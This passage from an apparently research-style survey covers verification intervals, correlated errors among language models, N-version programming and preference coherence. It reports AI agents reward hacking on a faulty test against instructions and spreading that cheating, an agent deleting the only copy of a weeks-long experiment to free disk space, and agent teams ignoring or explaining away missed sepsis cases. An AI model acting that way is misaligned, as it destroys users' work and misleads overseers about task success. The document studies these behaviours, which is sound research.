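Frequent checks are expensive, but with infrequent ones the model has to redo more work after each error. Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for the best interval:

k* = 1/2 × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

When errors are rare and checks take little compute, this is close to √(c/ε). Here it gives 3.99. In the experiment, an interval of 4 used the least compute of those tested, measured at 24.2. When the researchers counted each check as 4 or 16 model calls, the best intervals were 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. With checks counted as 16 calls, however, the formula puts the compute for intervals of 8 and 16 within 1% of each other, so that match is weaker evidence.

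In a further test on 100 new chains, Zhao and colleagues counted each check as 0.874 model calls, the amount they measured for a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-6 Astra. Their rule again called for a check every 4 steps. One chain failed, and the average chain used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls, exactly as forecast.

In both experiments, however, the verifier was an ordinary program with a price that the researchers simply assigned. It combined the constants for a segment into a single multiplication and addition, then compared its result with the model's, so it could have done the whole calculation itself. The experiments support the formula for choosing an interval, but they don't show that a comparably good verifier exists for tasks that need a language model.

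Mathematics problems provided a more realistic test, because GPT-6 Astra checked its own answers. Zhao and colleagues built 100 chains of 16 competition-style problems, in which each problem used the answer to an earlier one. They used 30 of the chains to prepare their forecasts and kept the other 70 for the test. Three of the methods they compared were:

| Method | Chains with every answer right | Input tokens per chain |
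|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One call per problem, with the full history | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One call per problem, with only the necessary information and a check | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

If the single call and the checked method were equally good, all six chains on which they differed would favour the same method only once in 32 times. Splitting the work into separate calls made little difference when the model had to reread the full history, so the check probably accounts for much of the gain, though the shorter prompts may also have helped. The single call succeeded on 64 of 70 chains, which implies an error rate of only about 0.6% per problem. If that rate held and errors were independent, it would get every answer right in only about 24% of chains 16 times as long.

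### Which tasks meet the conditions

MAKER's method requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, not just on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one state of a calculation to another, and that a statistical model with a single error rate fit its repeated answers poorly. Taking 15 votes per step still solved all six of their 16-step chains, with no wrong decision in 96 steps. But suppose that at one step in 1,000, GPT-6 Astra's most likely answer is wrong. A 16-step chain will usually contain no such step, but a 1,000-step chain has only a 37% chance of containing none, and extra votes at such a step make the wrong answer more likely to win.

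Small samples can't rule out steps at which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps of the puzzle and found no step that it got wrong both times. But even if the full puzzle had contained 100 such steps, a sample of that size would have included only about one. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one misleading phrasing doesn't affect every vote. Using several models might also help, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

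The steps also have to be separable, so that each call needs only a little information. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks and the last move are enough. But in many practical tasks, an early decision affects everything that follows. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the mistake was part of a plan or policy, so the agent would have repeated it. Zhao and colleagues' formula for checkpoints, by contrast, assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success.

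Returning to a checkpoint also can't undo what an agent has done outside its own memory. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run passed the benchmark because the project was built.

Good verifiers are scarce for such tasks. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in long runs. None scored above 27% on software tasks or 32% on computer-use tasks. Scout, a much smaller model they trained for this purpose, did better. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software tasks of SWE-bench. Even on Terminal-Bench,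 about one task in ten remained unsolved, which is far from the reliability that MAKER achieved.

Long calculations and fixed procedures meet all these conditions, but an ordinary program can often do them without a language model. Formal proofs are a more useful case. A proof checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step with little computation, although it can't find the proof by itself. With such a checker, the right step doesn't even have to be the model's most likely answer. The model still has to find intermediate claims that divide the proof into manageable parts, and a checker can confirm that a claim is true without showing that it helps prove the theorem.

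## Do models make the same mistakes?

MAKER completed a million steps because GPT-4.1 mini's wrong votes rarely outnumbered its right ones at any step. Voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share, so redundancy can improve a learned system less when its components' errors overlap more.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, r. It is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same questions. Suppose n voters have the same error rate and every pair of them has correlation r. Score each error as 1 and each right answer as 0. If one voter's score has variance v, the average score of the panel has variance

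v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent voters this would be v/n. The panel's average therefore varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters, which is its effective number of votes. Nine voters with r = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1. A hundred voters count as about 2.5, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 1/r, which is also 2.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

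The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same error rates on easy and hard questions would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong in 29 of 319 cases. Giving better models more weight hardly helped.

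By the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.79 votes. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer. The models called pairs contradictory much more often than people did, so some of their shared errors may also come from interpreting the task differently.

### The error that remains

The number of effective votes doesn't determine how often the majority will be wrong. Suppose 5% of questions lead every model to the same wrong answer, and each model errs independently 10% of the time on the rest.

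| Voters | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 9 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% |

In general, if a common cause makes all the voters fail together on a share π of questions, the majority's error is

π + (1 − π) × M,

where M is the majority's error on the remaining questions. More voters can shrink M towards zero, but π stays.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated a similar floor for questions that vary smoothly in difficulty. In their model, each voter's success depends partly on a difficulty that all voters share and partly on its own luck. If each is right with probability a, above 1/2, the error of infinitely many voters is

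Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and ρ measures how much the shared difficulty matters. For voters that are each 90% accurate, the floor is 2.1% when ρ is 0.4 and 7.6% when it is 0.8. Turkmen and colleagues also proved that the most accurate models make the best panel if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a less accurate model that fails on different questions may add more.

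Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the floor for three or more models cannot be worked out from the correlations between pairs of them. For example, suppose models A, B and C answer two sets of four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong on the history set | Wrong on the biology set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
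| 4 | C | B and C |

On both sets, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. Independence predicts this, so r is 0 and the formula gives three full votes. But the majority is wrong on one history question and three biology questions. To find out how well a vote works, somebody has to check the majority's answers against known ones.

### Programs written from one specification

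Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and the computer takes a vote on their outputs. The idea came from hardware, where physical wear can cause parts to fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that independence can't be assumed for software, because its faults come from design. Two programmers may overlook the same awkward case.

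*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. It used 27 versions, written by programmers working separately at two universities. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, the editor of a newsletter on embedded software. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would if their failures were independent.

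When components rarely fail, even a small overlap in their failures can make joint failure much more common. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. But if a tenth of each program's failures come from a case that both programmers overlooked, both fail on about one input in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

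When supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether versions fail independently. Versions that sometimes fail together may still be safer than one version, but the result shows that engineers can't calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that tests can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

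Cost was the other obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with many versions again, though the lower cost does not necessarily make the versions more independent.

### How often models share an error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions and 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most with ten options. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. They agreed 60% of the time on the four-option questions, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the other set, compared with 13% by chance.

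Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that accurate models get the ordinary questions right, so the questions they miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Whatever the reason, choosing the most accurate models for a panel tends to make it less diverse.

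Shared judgments also affect people who apply to many places. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models' agreement may not all be error.

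When models make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

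Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study, so although they conclude that it doesn't help, it would help someone who didn't know which model to trust. The gain was still much smaller than it would have been if the models had erred independently. The 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, and the majority of 15 independent models with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

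They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models' combined knowledge covers the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Chen found that when 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the same models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 questions. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so shared grading errors may have affected the result.

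Chen's largest test used 67 models from 21 providers and 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A method that selects one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%, and the best single model scored 83.6%. A statistical model of shared difficulty like Turkmen and colleagues', fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of problems. The excess suggests that some problems work like the trap questions above, but it is only about ten problems, so a few errors in the answer key would weaken this evidence.

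### What makes errors more independent

Some engineers assume that errors are independent because each call to a model uses a different random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) rely partly on this argument in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They report that voting among up to 13 calls, each wrong 5% of the time, reduces errors to 3.4 per million.

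They also derive a limit for correlated errors:

error ≤ (1 − r) × (error if independent) + r × p,

where p is the error rate of one call. They put r at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 0.05, the limit is then about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, so the formula can't guarantee their target. The paper nevertheless states that 11 votes would tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebraic mistake. Solving the formula for 3.4 errors per million gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005 with 13 votes, and 11 votes would miss the target even if errors were independent.

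Different seeds make repeated answers to one question independent of one another, but some questions are much harder for the model than others. The three models below each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong on average.

| When the model errs | Correlation between two tries | Error of nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time on every question | 0 | 0.003% |
| 40% of the time on one question in eight, never on the rest | 0.37 | 3.3% |
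| Always on one question in 20, never on the rest | 1 | 5% |

Sampling a model again with new seeds removes errors caused by an unlucky draw but doesn't change the model's preferred answer. In one of Chen's experiments, samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.80, so three samples were equivalent to only 1.15 independent votes.

Rewording the prompt can make errors less correlated if they depend on the wording, as the misread list at MAKER's hardest step may have, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Kohli found that the panel stayed at 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes under other prompts and temperatures, but each trial gave every member the same prompt, so the results don't show how a panel would do if each member read a different wording.

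Combining models with different training helps more. When Chen combined six models of similar accuracy, the correlation between them was 0.42. Three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. But the models have to be similarly accurate. Chen also took a vote within each of the 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, without matching the models for accuracy. On hard questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

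Models from different companies can make the same errors, since developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and the 17 models together were equivalent to about three independent votes. Bugaud tried having each family agree on one answer before the families voted, with better families' votes counting more. This raised accuracy by about half a point on one test but lowered it by 0.6 points on another, where it reduced the influence of the largest family, which was especially good at reading text in images.

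In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose panels of models by how the models write instead of who made them. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together, as a zip program would. Two answers that share many patterns compress into a smaller file. After correcting for length and for the characters used, they picked the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible five-model panels.

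They then tested these panels on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar ability. The diverse panels also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer got three votes. Choosing for diversity therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten, without any answer key for the benchmarks.

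Outside checks, such as a calculator or proof checker, can be the most independent of the models' errors, because their results don't depend on what the models learned from text. A second language model is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake itself.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate is

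p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. They then both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping r at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

Their experiments on 15 models gave a similar result. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal signals. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from another family.

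Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two checkers share errors. They gave the checkers pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one was true. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. This method misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The method could prove shared errors in only 2% to 11%.

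They therefore trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both checkers had accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of question, but only about 65% on new kinds. Guessing would achieve 50%.

### When agents copy one another

In all these tests, the models answered separately. Agents in a team often read one another's work, so one agent's error can become everybody's.

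Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each submission and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

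Agents seem to have taken the acceptance of cheats as permission to cheat. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record cheated. But agents can also learn how to cheat from seeing another agent's cheat, which may explain why rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

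Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each to test how far cheating would spread. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

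Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so cheating may spread differently in other work.

Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants avoid the decoy effect partly because most scouts see only one nest, whereas agents that share a record all see the same cheat. Hiding answers until all the agents have voted would prevent copying. MAKER does this by using separate calls, but a team can't do it if its members build on one another's code.

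Working in a team can also make each agent less careful. Suppose a checker working alone misses 10% of faults. Two such checkers with independent errors would together miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, together they would miss 16% even if their errors were still independent, which is worse than one careful checker. Von Neumann's calculations don't account for this, because adding a gate to his machines doesn't change how often the other gates fail.

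In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445.

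Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the teams were partly making a different trade-off. But the instructions said a missed case was fatal, and the same models working alone usually gave that more weight.

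Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Sonnet 4.6 is from the same model family as the agents, so it may have missed some of the same things they did, but the effects of changing the team were consistent with its explanation.

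The gap didn't reliably close when agents were given a group chat, when they reviewed one another's code, or when all eight coders were told that each was personally responsible for safety. Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. The only reliable remedy was to do this and also have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

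## Do language models choose and update beliefs consistently?

Votes and checks can correct an answer only if there is a right one. Many decisions that people now leave to language models have no right answer to check against, such as how much risk to take with a client's savings or which of two charities deserves a grant. Researchers can still test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, and whether it updates its beliefs by the right amount given new evidence.

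### What consistency requires

The usual tests come from expected utility theory, which von Neumann developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, before his lectures on unreliable gates. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, set out its four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
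- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third possibility doesn't change which is better.

For example, suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Now suppose they will get their chosen option only one time in four, and otherwise nothing. The options become a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Independence requires them to choose the $30 option again, but many people switch to the $45 option.

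If choices satisfy completeness and transitivity, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always picks the option with the higher number. If they satisfy all four axioms, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the utilities are 0 for nothing, 10 for $30 and 12 for $45. Then the sure $30 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has a utility of 9.6. In the second choice both utilities are a quarter as large, 2.5 and 2.4, so the order stays the same.

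An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money by making a series of trades that each look like an improvement, a problem known as the money pump. Suppose an agent managing a client's money prefers fund A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $10 to swap a fund for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, spending $30 to end up with the fund it started with.

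| Trade | Fund afterwards | Client's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $1,000 |
| Swap A for C | C | $990 |
| Swap C for B | B | $980 |
| Swap B for A | A | $970 |

After one round of circular trades, the client owns the same fund as before and has $30 less. After 33 rounds, the client has $10 left. An agent that remembered its earlier trades might stop sooner, and circular choices can be a sensible response to noise inside the chooser. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that any loss falls on the person the agent works for.

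Passing these tests doesn't show that a model has good values. A chooser that always preferred the outcome with more suffering could satisfy every axiom. Passing also doesn't show that a model has goals, since a program that always picks the alphabetically first option never produces a cycle. The tests also differ from error-incoherence, which compares repeated answers to one question. Below, a model "prefers" an option if it chooses it more often than the alternative.

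### The claim that values become coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that language models have coherent values, and that larger models' values are more coherent. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

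They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model chooses the better one 92% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

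Some of these values were disturbing, which shows that coherence is little evidence that values are good. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later also count against full consistency, because they fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the present value of a sum due in n months is that sum divided by 1 + kn. If k = 0.2, for example, a chooser would take $1,000 now over $1,100 next month, because the $1,100 is worth only $917 today. The same chooser would plan to wait for $1,100 in 13 months rather than take $1,000 in 12 months, because those sums are worth $306 and $294 today, but would switch to the $1,000 once the 12 months had passed. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o reverses its choices in this way, because their questions always offered the $1,000 immediately.

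### Stronger versions of the same outcome

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict choices between new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by strengthening and weakening outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, varying only the feature that made it desirable, to form a ladder of seven rungs. The researchers kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5. For each model, they compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing the win rates of one ladder's rungs against one statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the rungs get better.

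| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make the small model more coherent. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

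When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it chose the higher one about 99% of the time, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which rung was better. If it prefers rung 5 to rung 4, but also prefers rung 4 to some statement X and X to rung 5, its preferences form a cycle. Many failures were milder, because a win rate that drops from 90% to 80% fails the test without creating a cycle.

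A utility function can fit such choices well because it only has to capture the general trend. Suppose a ladder's win rates are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90%. The rule "higher rungs win more often" predicts most of these choices, but the curve fails because of the drop from 50% to 48%. Each curve has six steps, so if each step independently had a 14% chance of a drop, only 40% of curves would pass, which is close to GPT-5.4's score without reasoning.

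Ajayi and colleagues confirmed that the trend was real by fitting a formula to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and testing it on the rest. Given one trial where the model chose the rung and one where it didn't, the formula ranked the two correctly 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the rungs, the figure fell to 66.4%.

The pass rate has a weakness, however, because a flat curve also passes. A model that always chose the first option would produce a 50% win rate on every rung and score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its curves were notably flat, and with reasoning only 58% of them showed a statistically clear trend. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from choices that depend less on the rung.

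### When averages hide inconsistency

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the model's answers. This removes a preference for the first option, but it can create a consistent ranking that the model never followed. Suppose a model chooses among A, B and C with these probabilities:

| Order of presentation | A over B | B over C | A over C | Preferences |
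|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 40% | A over B over C over A |
| Reversed | 45% | 45% | 80% | A over C over B over A |
| Average | 67.5% | 67.5% | 60% | A over B over C |

Both orders produce a cycle, but the average doesn't. Condorcet's three voters had the opposite problem, with consistent individuals and an inconsistent majority.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real models. They asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two wrongs was worse. Together, the wrongs violated seven moral principles, including loyalty and physical care. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all.

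In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fit a single ranking, whereas coin flips for all 21 pairs would produce a ranking only about once in 416 sets. Only eight sets fit one when every pair had to have a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging, four of the five models had a complete ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets used to calculate it. A user who asks a question once, in one order, gets a choice from one of those sets, not from the average.

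Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that random noise around one true ranking does not explain these cycles. If a model has one ranking and every option is equally noisy, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

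For example, Chawla and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can break the 80% rule because it lets some outcomes be noisier than others. But it can't produce a cycle like this one, since under the formula the option with the higher average utility is chosen more than half the time.

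Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model draws each answer from one of several consistent rankings, perhaps because its training text came from people with different values. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. But the rankings don't necessarily represent competing values, since explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities had more people took nearly five rankings, even though only one ranking is right. Wasson and colleagues also tested for a mixture of rankings, and only 13 of their 60 sets met its requirements, so the explanation doesn't fit all inconsistent choices.

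### Choices about money

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models, again without reasoning, choices between investments that differed in expected return and risk. A score of 1 means perfect consistency.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preferences among three investments don't cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Odds between two investments stay the same when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

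Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants did well on the last test, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gemma 4 did worst. Its score corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds, which would turn an even split between two investments into about 94 to 6. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings stayed fairly stable while the strength of their preferences changed, so a decoy mattered mainly when two options were nearly tied. They averaged over both presentation orders before scoring preference cycles, so the high scores in the second row may hide some inconsistency.

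All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude with one number, β, in the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. Compare an investment with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15% with another whose figures are 12% and 30%. Qwen 3 8B, with β at 0.003, values them at 5.2 and 8.9 and picks the second. Ministral 3 8B, with β at 0.011, values them at 3.1 and 0.5 and picks the first. Both choices follow the same consistent formula, so consistency can't settle which model should manage someone's pension. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a level of risk aversion that they had chosen in advance, and its later choices matched the target closely.

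Language models seem to satisfy the four axioms more often when they reason first. Tak and colleagues found this in several model families, using questions about money and ethics. But a consistent answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning supports it. Offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B reasoned that "Indifferent" was probably the correct reply because it couldn't really choose, then picked the $30. Its choices were also easy to change through the prompt. When instructed to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

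### When preferred outcomes become rewards

If fitted utilities were like human desires, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities with Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

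They then asked each model to write texts for a competition: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality, if the model's text won. The promised outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the resulting texts without seeing the promises.

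The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal for effort produced texts that won 76.8% of the time, so the models hadn't already been doing their best. Reasoning made no difference on the essays, the only task on which the researchers tried it.

The stated outcome seemed to affect the writing only when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those texts won 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the weaker writing may be a learned form of refusal. A model might ignore the other rewards because it treats them as fiction, or because training has taught it to serve every user equally well.

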